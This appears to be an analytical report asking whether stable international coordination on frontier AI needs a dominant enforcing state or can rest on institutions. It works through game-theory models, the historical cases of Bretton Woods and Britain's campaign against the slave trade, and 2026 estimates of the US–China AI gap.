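# Does stable AI coordination require a dominant enforcer, or can institutions suffice?

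## What the question asks and what each theory predicts

International coordination on AI means that several states accept common limits on how anyone within their borders builds, tests or releases frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Each state gives something up by accepting these limits, and no world government can make the others keep their promises. Since the 1970s, scholars of international relations have argued, mostly about trade and money, over whether such promises can last without one dominant power to back them. One camp thinks they can't, at least not for long, while the other thinks repeated dealings, monitoring and common rules can sustain them. For AI, the question is open in practice as well as in theory. Chatham House, a London policy institute, judges that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both the United States and China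 at present, and thinks a durable system may come only after a crisis.

States could make quite different agreements about AI. They might cap the compute (specialised chips and data centres) used to train a single model. They might require tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, before a company releases a model. They might promise to warn one another when something goes wrong, or to guard model weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

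States have a reason to break each promise. A state that quietly exceeds the cap gets a stronger model than its rivals, and one that waives the tests gets its products out sooner. Reporting an incident is embarrassing and may reveal weak spots to a rival. Guarding weights is expensive, while part of the harm from a theft falls on other countries. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, warned that states with lighter regulation may gain a competitive edge, which could lead to a race to the bottom.

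### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists have a standard model for this kind of temptation. Suppose two states, A and B, agree to cap training. Each can keep or break the cap, and neither learns what the other did until later. The numbers are payoffs, with A's listed first, and higher is better.

| | B keeps the cap | B breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks the cap** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

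If B keeps the cap, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the cap, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. So whatever B does, A does better by breaking the cap. The same is true for B, so both break it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

Now suppose that each cheat faces a penalty of more than 2 points for a breach. Breaking the cap alone then brings less than 3 points, and breaking it together brings each side less than minus 1, so keeping it is the better choice in every case. Much of the disagreement between the theories is about whether that penalty can come from a powerful state that punishes cheats or from the future dealings that a cheat stands to lose.

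The exact payoffs don't matter much, but their order does, and it is not obvious that AI has this order. If an unchecked race might end in catastrophe for both sides, the payoff when both cheat should perhaps be minus 2 instead of 1. A state that expects its rival to cheat would then rather keep the cap and take 0. This is the game of chicken. In *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), the political scientist Stephen Krasner reports an argument by Arthur Stein that common rules can help in this game too.

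The prospects for cooperation are much worse if each state cares only about being ahead. A's payoff in each box is then its original payoff minus B's, which comes to 0 when both keep the cap, 0 when both break it, 5 when only A cheats and minus 5 when only B does. Neither state now gains anything from the agreement. Krasner concluded more generally that cooperative rules are irrelevant where states try to maximise the difference between their own gains and others', and he cited the scarcity of such rules in security matters.

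Chatham House's account of the US–China race comes uncomfortably close to that case, since it describes both sides as seeking an advantage that no rival could match. But Tallberg and colleagues suggest that the logic may apply less to non-military uses of AI, where more joint gains are possible. A scheme for incident warnings could be an ordinary prisoner's dilemma even if a cap on military systems is closer to a pure contest.

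Coordination among many states is also difficult because a lower risk of an AI disaster is a public good, which benefits every state whether or not it helped pay for it. For example, if a laboratory tests every frontier model for dangerous abilities, a state that contributes nothing to its budget is still safer, and a small state's contribution would barely change what the laboratory can do. States can therefore free-ride, enjoying the benefit while leaving the cost to others. If enough of them do, the laboratory will not be funded.

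### Three kinds of dominance

Whether coordination needs a dominant power is an ambiguous question, because a state or company can be dominant in one way and weak in another. A hegemon is a state with far more economic and military power than any other in the system. A dominant enforcer is an actor that can single-handedly make others keep an agreement. A dominant developer is a state or company far ahead of all others in building AI.

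A hegemon, a dominant enforcer and the leader in AI can easily be different actors. A hegemon with the world's largest navy may be unable to see what a foreign data centre is running, or unwilling to do what it would take to stop it. A middle power that controlled every source of advanced chips could be a dominant enforcer for a training cap but for little else. A company with the best model in the world has no obvious means of making China, or even its own competitors, obey a treaty.

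That last case matters because the leading developers are companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of firms in China produce competitive models. Chatham House notes that, outside China's state-directed laboratories, private firms make the most consequential decisions about AI development, largely out of public view. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. A government that signs an agreement on AI therefore has a second enforcement problem, which is getting companies at home to comply.

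### Who leads, and by how much

The United States leads in frontier AI in December 2026, probably by several months. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index, and every model at the top of it since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen. Those figures end around the start of 2026, but government evaluators have since tested particular models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, in tests summarised by Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Britain's AI Security Institute found a shorter lag on computer-security tasks. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July that the institute had found two leading Chinese models performing like American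 ones from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

Single releases give a less steady picture. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by September. Its strengths were also uneven. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models on security tasks. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max of November, however, ranks above some versions of Anthropic's and Google's latest models on one test in a ranking by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

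Two recent press estimates of the AI gap between China and the US could both be roughly right, though they seem to conflict, because a small difference in score can take months to close. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. In November, Ahmed (2026) put the lag at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Epoch AI, for example, found that the best models with freely downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. That lag came to 8 points, or about 5 per cent, on an index where GPT-5.2 Pro scores about 152.

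No company or country is a dominant developer in any strong sense. Three American firms compete for the lead, and Chinese firms are within a year of them. Whether a lead of several months counts as "far ahead" depends on how fast the field is moving and what the leader could do with the time, and benchmarks can't determine either. The US-led restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking machines are a separate source of power, and they would affect enforcement even if the gap in models closed.

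### The two theories

Hegemonic stability theory is the view that international order and cooperation depend on a dominant state, or hegemon. It goes back to the economist Charles Kindleberger, who in *The World in Depression* (1973) blamed the depth of the 1930s slump partly on the lack of a country able and willing to lead the world economy. The theory draws on an earlier point by the economist Mancur Olson, that an actor that gains enough from a public good may pay for it alone. In the political scientist Robert Gilpin's more coercive version, the hegemon writes the rules to suit itself and makes others follow them. The theory's name therefore covers two different roles for the hegemon, paying for shared goods and forcing others to comply.

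Liberal institutionalism is the view that self-interested states can sustain cooperation through institutions without a hegemon. Its central author is the political scientist Robert Keohane, who also coined the phrase "hegemonic stability" in 1980. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) asked why so many areas of international life have settled rules if realists are right that world politics is a struggle for power with no authority above the states. In his book *After Hegemony* (1984), he accepted the realists' assumption that states are selfish but argued that institutions let them watch one another and deal with one another repeatedly, so that cooperation could outlive American predominance.

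### Regimes and three ways to explain them

Both sides speak of "regimes". In Krasner's definition, which became the standard one, a regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which states' expectations converge in one area. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are general standards of rights and duties. Rules are specific requirements and prohibitions, and procedures are the accepted ways of making joint decisions. For AI, the principle might be that a badly controlled model in one country endangers people in every country, and the norm might be that states have a duty to warn each other. A rule might set a deadline for these warnings, and a procedure might let members change the deadline by vote.

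These distinctions give "stable" a usable meaning. A regime survives if its members raise a compute cap because chips have improved, but it ends if they give up the idea that training needs limits, even if the treaty text stays the same. Secret cheating falls between the two. In Krasner's example, governments that bug embassies weaken the regime that protects diplomats but leave its norm intact because they act secretly, whereas Iran's seizure of American diplomats challenged the norm itself. Krasner also distinguished regimes from one-off bargains that last only until the balance of power and interests shifts. The economist Susan Strange doubted this difference existed. She argued that regimes were "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or perceived interests shifted, and that the word "regime" merely hid the role of power.

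AI governance has many rules but no central authority. Tallberg and colleagues describe it as a "regime complex", a web of partly overlapping arrangements without a clear hierarchy. They cite a Council of Europe count of AI governance initiatives launched between 2015 and 2021, which found 166 by international organisations and 154 by national authorities. Most of these initiatives are non-binding guidelines, so their number is poor evidence of cooperation.

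*Integrating theories of international regimes* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 2000) sorts explanations of regimes into three strands. Realists explain regimes by power. They argue that states worry about who gains more, because a partner may later become an enemy, and that institutions matter only weakly. Liberal institutionalists, whom the paper calls "neoliberals", explain regimes by interests. In their view, states want to gain and mainly fear being cheated, which monitoring can remedy. The third strand explains regimes by shared knowledge. Some scholars in this strand study how experts in different countries come to agree on what causes a danger, and how governments then learn from them. Others go further and argue that long cooperation changes how states see themselves, so that they end up keeping rules because they consider it proper.

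The knowledge strand covers a possibility that the other two miss, that governments see different dangers in AI. ABC News reported in September 2026 that both governments were voicing concern about AI while racing to build it, but their concerns were not obviously the same. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned of hostile forces using AI against the country's political and ideological security, and named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as tools that could find and exploit security flaws. A joint cap on training would do little to address that worry.

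Hasenclever and colleagues think the power and interest strands can be combined, with realist expectations holding where relative gains matter a lot and institutionalist ones where they don't. That seems sensible, but it depends heavily on judging which situation one is in, and people disagree about that for AI.

### Where the predictions part

Washington and Beijing have no enforceable AI agreement, but both theories can explain this, so it does not favor either one. According to Chatham House, the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry by treaty, and a hegemonic stability theorist would expect little to happen when the strongest state declines to lead. The same analysis says China cannot accept verification (the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement) if it gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. An institutionalist would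 also expect little to happen when one side cannot accept verification.

Whether a regime survives its hegemon's decline is a better test, but both theories allow for some survival. Hegemonic stability theorists describe an "afterglow", a limited period in which habit, inertia and fear of change keep the old rules going. Institutionalists expect survival because states cannot easily recover what they invested in a regime and put it to other uses. A few more years of compliance would fit either theory, so the test depends on how long the regime survives and what its members do once following the rules starts to harm them.

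| | Hegemonic stability theory | Liberal institutionalism | Evidence that would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When do agreements form?** | When one state is strong enough to lead and wants to | When states see joint gains and can watch one another | Costly agreements that states founded without a hegemon |
| **Who pays?** | The hegemon, far beyond its share | The members, each because it gains more than it spends | Who funded the shared good, and who stopped when others did |
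| **Who punishes cheats?** | The hegemon | The other members, who withdraw their cooperation and remember | Who bore the cost of responding to known breaches |
| **What if the leading state weakens or leaves?** | The rules decay after an afterglow | The rules last while members still gain from them | Compliance decades later, when it is expensive |

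## A dominant state that pays for the shared good

*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes a "benevolent" strand of the theory from a "coercive" one. In the benevolent strand, the hegemon contributes more than its share to the shared good because it gains more than anyone else. This reasoning comes from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which examines why groups with a common interest so often fail to act on it.

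### When one state gains enough to pay alone

Suppose a laboratory for testing frontier models costs 100 a year, and its work is worth 200 a year to all states together. A state that receives 60 per cent of the benefit gets 120, so it will pay the full cost if it has to, because it still comes out 20 ahead. The other states get the remaining 80 without paying. Olson called such a group "privileged", meaning that at least one member would rather supply the good alone than go without it.

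If ten equal states share the same 200, each gets 20, so none will pay 100 alone. Nobody builds the laboratory, although it is worth twice what it costs. Splitting the cost may not work either. If every state gives 10, each ends up 10 better off than with no laboratory. But if the laboratory's value falls in proportion to its budget, a state that keeps its 10 loses only 2 in safety, so every state has a reason not to contribute.

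Olson's condition is that one state's share of the benefit must exceed the cost divided by the total benefit, which is one half in this example. Power matters only indirectly. A hegemon usually has the most to lose from disorder, but a very powerful state that didn't believe in the danger would see little benefit to itself and would not pay. If the laboratory cost 4 instead of 100, any state with slightly more than 2 per cent of the benefit would have reason to build it, so building it would not require a hegemon.

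### The Depression without a stabiliser

Charles Kindleberger applied this reasoning to the world economy. In 1947, as a US State Department official, he had helped draft the proposal behind the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Western Europe. He had therefore seen what a rich state could do for other states. Cohen (2008), in *A Really Big Question*, describes hegemonic stability theory as in a sense "simply the Marshall Plan writ large".

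Kindleberger thought a stable world economy needed "a stabilizer, one stabilizer". This had to be a country that would keep its market open to goods that others could not sell elsewhere, keep up long-term lending abroad during a downturn, and provide emergency cash in a financial panic. A fuller version of the list adds keeping exchange rates fairly steady and coordinating national economic policies. These jobs are most expensive when they are most needed. Keeping a market open in a slump exposes struggling producers at home to more competition, and a country that lends in a panic may not be repaid. Every trading country benefits from the stability, so each would prefer that another country provide it.

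In Kindleberger's account, Britain had paid for the shared good before 1914 but could no longer afford to afterwards, while the United States could afford to and refused. *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (Krasner 1976) describes the American side. During the 1920s, American loans went to Germany, German reparations went to France and Britain, and France and Britain sent war-debt payments back to the United States. These payments depended on continued American lending, yet the US government would not accept that the debts and reparations were connected. American credit contracted in the late 1920s. The Smoot-Hawley Tariff of 1930 triggered protectionism abroad, and Britain had to leave the gold standard in September 1931. In 1933, President Roosevelt took the dollar off gold just before an international conference on monetary repair, invalidating the assumptions behind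 the meeting.

There were exceptions. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York tried to hold its interest rates below London's to protect the pound, and President Hoover called for a moratorium on war debts and reparations in June 1931. From 1934, the United States signed trade treaties that cut many of its tariffs by an average of 44 per cent, though from a very high level.

Kindleberger's diagnosis is plausible but hard to test, because we can't observe how the 1930s would have gone with a more generous America. Krasner wasn't sure that the United States was big enough for the role. In the late 1920s its share of world trade was only 26 per cent larger than the next country's, and its share of foreign investment 55 per cent larger, whereas Britain's shares in the late nineteenth century had been about double those of its nearest rival. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and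 Small Groups*, also cites work by the economist Barry Eichengreen suggesting that the slump would have led to the same outcome without the provocation of the American tariff. The period does show fairly clearly that a state can have the means to act as stabiliser long before it is willing to do so. The United States was the world's strongest economy by 1919 but did not take on the role until after 1945.

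### Bretton Woods and its end in 1971

When the United States did step in, it took on a large role. At Bretton Woods in 1944, the wartime allies agreed on a monetary system in which other currencies had fixed values against the dollar, and Washington promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold. Krasner calls the system "basically an American creation". Growing trade required a supply of money that everyone would accept, and American deficits provided it by sending more dollars abroad than came back. The size of the American economy gave foreigners confidence in those dollars.

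The United States also accepted trade barriers that hurt its own exporters, including Japanese import restrictions and the European Common Market's external tariffs, to keep those countries on its side in the Cold War. But it used its economic leverage over Britain to break up the British Empire's system of preferential tariffs, and it offered military protection that gave its allies an overwhelming reason to accept an open economy. It is hard to separate benevolence from coercion in this record, so the policy shouldn't be read as simple generosity.

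The arrangement also weakened the American position it depended on. The deficits that supplied the world with dollars added to the claims on American gold, while other economies grew faster. According to Cohen, the United States produced a third of world output in 1950 and less than a quarter 25 years later. Some of that decline came from the postwar recovery of Europe and Japan, which had been a goal of American policy. In 1971, after years of deficits, the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold and imposed a 10 per cent surcharge on imports for four months. The system of fixed exchange rates collapsed. Economic cooperation continued in other forms, but the United States no longer underwrote it on the old terms.

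This is a discouraging precedent for an AI agreement that relied on a single payer. The success of the good it paid for could make the payer poorer relative to the others, and the payer could then change the terms unilaterally.

### Krasner's test

Krasner's 1976 article set the terms of the debate for more than a decade. He assumed that states pursue income, growth, political power and social stability, and asked when these goals would favour open trade. A large, technically advanced state gains income from open markets. It also gains power because it can threaten to stop trade, which would hurt its partners more than itself. Krasner concluded that openness was most likely while a hegemon was rising. The article therefore tests whether hegemony and open trade go together, and only indirectly whether hegemons pay to benefit other states.

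Krasner measured openness by tariffs, the ratio of trade to national income, and how far countries traded inside regional blocs. He measured power by income per head, the size of the economy, and shares of world trade and investment, each time comparing the leader with the next country. The table shows his results for six periods, with trade shares as an example of the power figures.

| Period | Leader's share of world trade compared with the next country's | What happened to trade | Does it fit? |
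|---|---|---|---|
| **1820–1879** | Britain: 2.0 times in 1860, 2.2 times in 1880 | It opened | Yes |
| **1880–1900** | Britain: 2.2 times in 1890 | It closed modestly | Yes |
| **1900–1913** | Britain: 1.2 times in 1913 | It opened | No |
| **1919–1939** | United States: 1.3 times in 1928 | It closed | No |
| **1945–1960** | United States: 1.4 times in 1950, 2.2 times in 1958 | It opened | Yes |
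| **1960 to the early 1970s** | United States: 1.2 times in 1973 | It opened | No |

Half of Krasner's periods fit his theory, and one of those, the late nineteenth century, is a weak case. Britain's lead in trade had hardly changed by 1890, although its lead over the United States in income per head shrank from 30 per cent in 1880 to 5 per cent in 1899. Krasner writes that cheap grain from the American Midwest precipitated the new European tariffs, and railways would have brought that grain to market whichever state was dominant. Even in the decades when Britain was strongest, the United States kept its tariffs high. The American economy had outgrown Britain's by 1860, and Britain could neither entice nor compel the United States to lower them.

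Krasner used domestic politics to explain the cases that did not fit. After Britain opened its grain market in 1846, exporters and City of London bankers grew strong enough to defend free trade long after Britain's lead had begun to shrink. American industries that had grown up behind tariffs had easy access to the congressional committees that set them, so the United States stayed protectionist in the 1920s even though freer trade would have served its interests. Krasner thought that states generally change course only after a catastrophe.

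This is persuasive as history, but it makes the theory much less useful for prediction. If a state may start acting as a hegemon decades after it becomes one, and continue for decades after it declines, very few sequences of events would count against the theory. The theory would also be little help in judging what a leading state is likely to do about AI in the next five years.

### Later tests

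Historians and political scientists have found that the British case does not fit the theory neatly. McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, concluded that Britain mostly did not behave as the theory implies a hegemon should. He instead attributed changes in European tariffs to a "political business cycle". Lacher and Germann (2012), in *Before Hegemony*, report a broader criticism that the theory's supporters never showed how Britain's economic weight produced an open order among states.

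Scholars don't even agree on how open Britain was. The economic historian John Nye compared tariff revenue with the value of imports and concluded that France had the more liberal trade policy for most of the century. Irwin (1993) disputed this in *Free Trade and Protection in Nineteenth-Century Britain and France Revisited*. Tariff revenue is an awkward measure of protection, because a duty on tea raises money without protecting any British tea grower, while a duty high enough to keep a product out raises nothing.

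Monetary history also offers evidence both for and against the theory. Eichengreen found this in a 1989 study, summarised by Cohen, of how the classical gold standard, the interwar system and Bretton Woods began, ran and fell apart. In Cohen's reading, hegemony was neither necessary nor sufficient for the rise or fall of these systems.

Statistical studies are also split. In *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade*, Mansfield (1992) described the effect of hegemony on trade as a matter of heated debate. Allen (2015), in *The Influence of Regional Power Distributions on Interdependence*, found that the disagreement had lasted four decades, with some studies reporting no correlation between concentrated power and open trade and others a robust one. Allen placed Mansfield's later work among the studies that reproduced Krasner's result with different definitions of power. In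 *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) called the record on trade mixed and the theory "rather thoroughly discredited".

Allen thought global measures obscured regional differences, so he measured how far one country dominated each state's neighbourhood, which he defined as the countries that shared a border with it or lay within 400 miles across water. He then ran regressions on trade between pairs of countries, using records that go back to 1870, and found that states in neighbourhoods with a single dominant power traded less than states whose neighbours were evenly matched. He argues that evenly matched rivals watch each other, which leaves the global leader with less enforcement to do. If so, a hegemon's success depends partly on how power is spread among the other states.

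In *Hegemonic Globalization*, Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) collected the largest and newest dataset, about 77,000 treaties from 1800 to 2020. In their theory, the hegemon doesn't need to pay anyone. Countries trade more easily when their rules are similar, so a very large economy draws others towards its own rules, and each country that moves makes moving more attractive for the rest. Being a hegemon was associated with an extra 5 to 8 percentage points of all the treaties signed in a decade, after allowing for a country's population and exports. That is a large difference, since even the largest powers sign only 10 to 25 per cent. Pairs of countries with more treaties between them also traded more, though Broner and colleagues warn that this is a correlation and that trade may also lead to treaties.

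That result is weaker evidence here than it looks. Each country's score is its share of the world total, so the regression can show that hegemons sign more treaties than other states, but not that states sign more treaties overall when there is a hegemon. Signing a treaty also doesn't show that a state complied with it. The raw totals rise under British and American leadership and collapse in the two world wars, but a world war would interrupt treaty-making under any distribution of power.

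### What the theory has to assume

Snidal objected more fundamentally that both strands of the theory need two assumptions, that the thing at stake is a public good and that states are incapable of collective action. If states can act collectively, hegemony is just one special case of cooperation. In Snidal's models, a hegemon's decline could even improve matters.

In the laboratory example, suppose that a second laboratory would also cost 100 but add only 150 in benefits. A hegemon with 60 per cent of the benefit would gain 90 from it and would not build it alone. If each small state leaves it to the others, only one laboratory gets built. Now suppose the hegemon's share falls to 40 per cent while another state's rises to 35. Neither will pay for even one laboratory alone. But if they agree to split the cost of both, each pays 100, and the former hegemon gets 140 in benefits while its partner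 gets 122.5. The world then has two laboratories, and the former hegemon's net gain has doubled from 20 to 40. This depends on both states keeping the agreement, and whether a small group can do that is a separate question.

Stone and colleagues reached a related result in a mathematical model where states meet repeatedly and the largest one moves first. It chooses which states to ask and how much to demand of them, and they decide what to contribute. A very large leader gathers a narrow coalition of heavy contributors and builds institutions. As the leader weakens, participation generally rises and the coalition does less. This is not a finding about real states, but it suggests that the breadth and depth of cooperation should be judged separately, since a declining hegemon might get more states to sign an AI agreement that commits them to less.

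The public-good assumption is doubtful for trade. A country can close its market to any country that keeps its own closed, and China and Russia both spent years trying to get into the World Trade Organization. Gowa and others therefore argued that much international cooperation produces goods that members can withhold from outsiders. Free-riding is a smaller problem for such goods, so they don't need a benefactor. The political scientist Kenneth Oye added that governments sometimes make a good public on purpose. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, for example, a tariff cut for one member goes to all of them. The large trading states tolerated some free-riding because negotiating separately with every partner would have been a greater burden.

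Other critics doubted that a hegemon would want to pay. A country large enough to move world prices can profit from a moderate tariff, because foreigners bear part of the cost. John Conybeare therefore argued that hegemons may have the strongest incentive of all to exploit weaker states. Gowa answered that a hegemon that expects to deal with the same partners for years has a reputation to protect. She also collected estimates of what free trade cost Britain, the most famous benefactor in the literature. One estimate was a loss of no more than 4 per cent of national income compared with the most profitable tariff. Another was a loss of about half a per cent in the very short run, but a net gain once other countries' tariff cuts were counted.

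Gowa nonetheless thought the critics had overstated their case. The theory's assumptions may be crude, but they capture real barriers to cooperation. For example, each state's best policy depends on what the others do, and each knows things the others don't. This seems to me the best reason to keep part of the theory, because a state that provides the shared good alone doesn't have to trust others to contribute. Gowa thought the theory's most serious flaw was that it neglected the politics of trade between states with no authority above them.

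Another problem is that the theory generalises from two cases, late Victorian Britain and the United States around the 1950s, as Stone and colleagues note. More data cannot easily fix this. One of the measures used by Broner and colleagues counts Britain as the hegemon up to the 1910s and the United States from the 1940s, so two centuries of treaties still include only two hegemons. Both were also trading nations with advanced industries and large navies, and two examples are too few to show which of these features mattered or whether any of them would matter for AI.

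### Which AI safety goods one state can supply

For some public goods, it hardly matters how much the richest state spends, although the argument so far has assumed that the only question is who pays. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this limit on spending in 1983 with a round island whose residents each maintain a stretch of sea wall. The wall is a weakest-link good, because the sea comes in over the lowest stretch and so the height of that stretch determines everyone's safety. Defence against a single incoming missile is the opposite, a best-shot good, because one accurate battery saves the whole island and the others add nothing.

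Suppose three states make efforts of 9, 3 and 1. A best-shot good then reaches a level of 9, and a weakest-link good reaches 1. Where efforts add up, as with contributions to the laboratory, the level is 13. If the leading state raises its effort from 9 to 20, the best-shot good rises to 20 and the sum rises to 24, but the weakest-link good stays at 1.

AI safety includes tasks of each kind, along with some that depend on every capable state holding back.

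| Task | What decides the result | What one rich state can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Research on making AI safe, and tests for dangerous abilities** | The best work that anyone publishes | Nearly all of it |
| **Warnings about incidents** | The sum of what states report | Report its own, and pay for a shared warning centre |
| **Guarding model weights** | The least secure holder of a comparable model | Secure its own, and help others if they accept help |
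| **Keeping to a cap on training** | Restraint by every state able to exceed it | Keep its own developers under the cap |

Safety research is the shared good best suited to a single funder. If a government pays to develop a reliable way of detecting when a model is deceiving its users, and publishes it, developers everywhere can use it at little extra cost. Under Olson's condition, the funder may not need to be a hegemon, because the research costs little compared with the damage it might prevent. A middle power or a charitable foundation could have enough at stake to pay for it. Britain's £100 million for its AI Safety Institute was a contribution of this kind. But several potential funders may each wait for another to pay first.

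However, a company that finds a better way to control its models may keep it secret for commercial advantage, which turns a potential public good into one of Gowa's goods that members can withhold. Even if one actor does publish a test, it protects nobody from a developer that doesn't run it.

With a weakest-link good, a rich state can help if the weakest member lacks only money or skill. The campaign to eradicate smallpox worked partly this way, sending outside money and expertise to countries that could not have managed alone. Securing model weights is harder. The United States could pay for better security at a friendly country's data centres, but China would be very unlikely to invite American engineers into its leading laboratories, and the United States might not want to make those laboratories more secure. Some developers also publish their weights. The best of these open models have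 recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so even perfect security at the leading American companies would keep a given level of ability out of general circulation for only a short time.

Restraint is harder still, because a state that exceeds a training cap may be able to comply but do better by cheating. In principle, a hegemon could pay it to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start of this report, a state gets 5 by breaking the cap alone and 3 by keeping it, so a reward of slightly more than 2 would have the same effect as a penalty of that size. But a payer with the payoffs in that table would be left with slightly less than the 1 it gets if both sides break the cap, so it would do better not to pay. A hegemon that valued mutual restraint at 10 instead of 3 could afford the payment, but it would have to pay every state able to exceed the cap and check that each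 was complying. The payments would also give other states a reason to build large data centres so that they could be paid not to use them.

If the two states care only about which of them is ahead, no payment can work, since any gain for one is a loss for the other. The only option left is for the leader to restrain itself, which it can do without anyone's permission. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. If the American government halted its country's laboratories, and Chinese developers kept up their pace without new American models to learn from, the next level of ability would arrive about seven months later.

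## A dominant state that forces others to comply

A leading state that cannot buy restraint from others may be able to force it on them. Robert Gilpin made this argument most fully in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his account, the winners of a great war write the rules on territory, trade and diplomacy to suit themselves. Other states mostly obey without a fight, because they remember who won and expect that refusing would leave them worse off than complying. Gilpin called this reputation for power "prestige" and thought it worked among states roughly as authority works within a state.

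A hegemon that can make others contribute to a shared good doesn't have to gain enough from it to pay for it alone. Whether the others end up better off depends on what the hegemon demands. Gilpin expected such orders to weaken as the cost of policing them rises and rivals adopt the leader's methods and grow faster. In 1975 he had warned that multinational companies could speed this up by spreading advanced technology from leading states to rising ones.

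### What a threat needs in order to work

Powerful states usually fail when they try to coerce others. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) cites three counts of American threats, in which 18, 29 and 31 per cent succeeded. Stronger states in general got what they demanded 36 per cent of the time.

A threat can fail in four ways. The penalty may be smaller than the target's gain from cheating. The enforcer may never learn of the breach, or may decide that punishing it is not worth it. And the target may expect punishment even if it complies, which leaves it no reason to do so. Pauly thinks that scholars and officials neglect this last problem. In US National Security Strategy documents since 1987, he found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as matching assurances that compliance would avert punishment.

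The cap on training shows how the four points interact. A state gains 2 points by cheating while the other side complies. Suppose the enforcer discovers 80 per cent of breaches and punishes 75 per cent of those it discovers. A state that cheats then has a 60 per cent chance of punishment, so a 5-point penalty averages 3 points, which exceeds the gain from cheating. The other rows each change one or two of these numbers.

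| Situation | Penalty | Chance of punishment after cheating | Chance of punishment after complying | Average extra cost of cheating | Is it more than 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everything works** | 5 | 60% | 0% | 3.0 | Yes |
| **The enforcer discovers only 40% of breaches** | 5 | 30% | 0% | 1.5 | No |
| **The enforcer punishes only 25% of those it discovers** | 5 | 20% | 0% | 1.0 | No |
| **The target doubts it will be spared** | 5 | 60% | 30% | 1.5 | No |
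| **The enforcer doubles the penalty** | 10 | 60% | 30% | 3.0 | Yes |
| **The bigger threat also convinces the target that punishment is coming anyway** | 10 | 60% | 50% | 1.0 | No |

The last row is a simple version of what Pauly calls the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more credible make the promise to withhold punishment less credible. He gives three reasons why a target might expect punishment even after giving in. The coercer may use the same penalty to enforce other demands. A second coercer with its own grievances may punish the target regardless of what the first one promised. And a concession may reveal something the coercer didn't know, such as the size of a secret programme, and so invite new threats. Coercers can reduce these fears by tying each penalty to a single demand, restraining others who might undermine the promise, and showing the target how much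 they already know.

### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Britain had been the largest participant in the Atlantic slave trade when it banned its own trade in 1807, and it then spent sixty years trying to end other countries'. According to Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar at the end of that period. They estimate that about 5,000 British people died in the effort, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of nearly 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

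Britain spent only 0.05 per cent of its national income on the navy, the courts and diplomacy. Most of the rest of the cost was business lost because Britain gave up the trade while its competitors kept it, and by 1850 its share of world sugar production had fallen to 15 per cent. Enforcing the rule on other countries therefore cost Britain far less than obeying it. The case also fits Gilpin's theory poorly, since a hegemon writing rules to enrich itself would not have chosen this one.

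British operations off West Africa involved up to 36 vessels and more than 4,000 men at their peak in the 1840s and 1850s, according to The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships*. The Maritime Executive's *Enforcing the Rule of Law* puts the number of slave ships seized between 1808 and 1863 at about 1,600. The navy freed nearly 200,000 people, about 6 per cent of the estimated 3.2 million whom slavers took from West Africa over the same years. The trade fell much less than one might expect given that Britain had the world's strongest navy. Slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people a decade between 1811 and 1850, compared with 771,000 in the 1790s.

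Law limited Britain's suppression of the slave trade more than a shortage of ships did. In the *Le Louis* case of 1817, a British court ruled that the navy had no right to search foreign vessels in peacetime, so Britain needed a treaty with every country whose flag a slaver might fly. *A Case Study of the Construction of International Hierarchy* (Keene, 2007) describes a treaty network that included European maritime powers, new American republics, Muslim rulers in northern and eastern Africa, and chiefs on the West African coast. Under some of the treaties, courts with judges from both countries decided what happened to captured ships. But the United States refused to let the British search its ships, and France, which had agreed in 1831, forced Britain to suspend the arrangement in 1845. Slavers changed flags to avoid searches. *Antislavery Courts* (Martinez, 2008) lists non-participation,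 loopholes and reluctant treaty partners among the courts' limitations.

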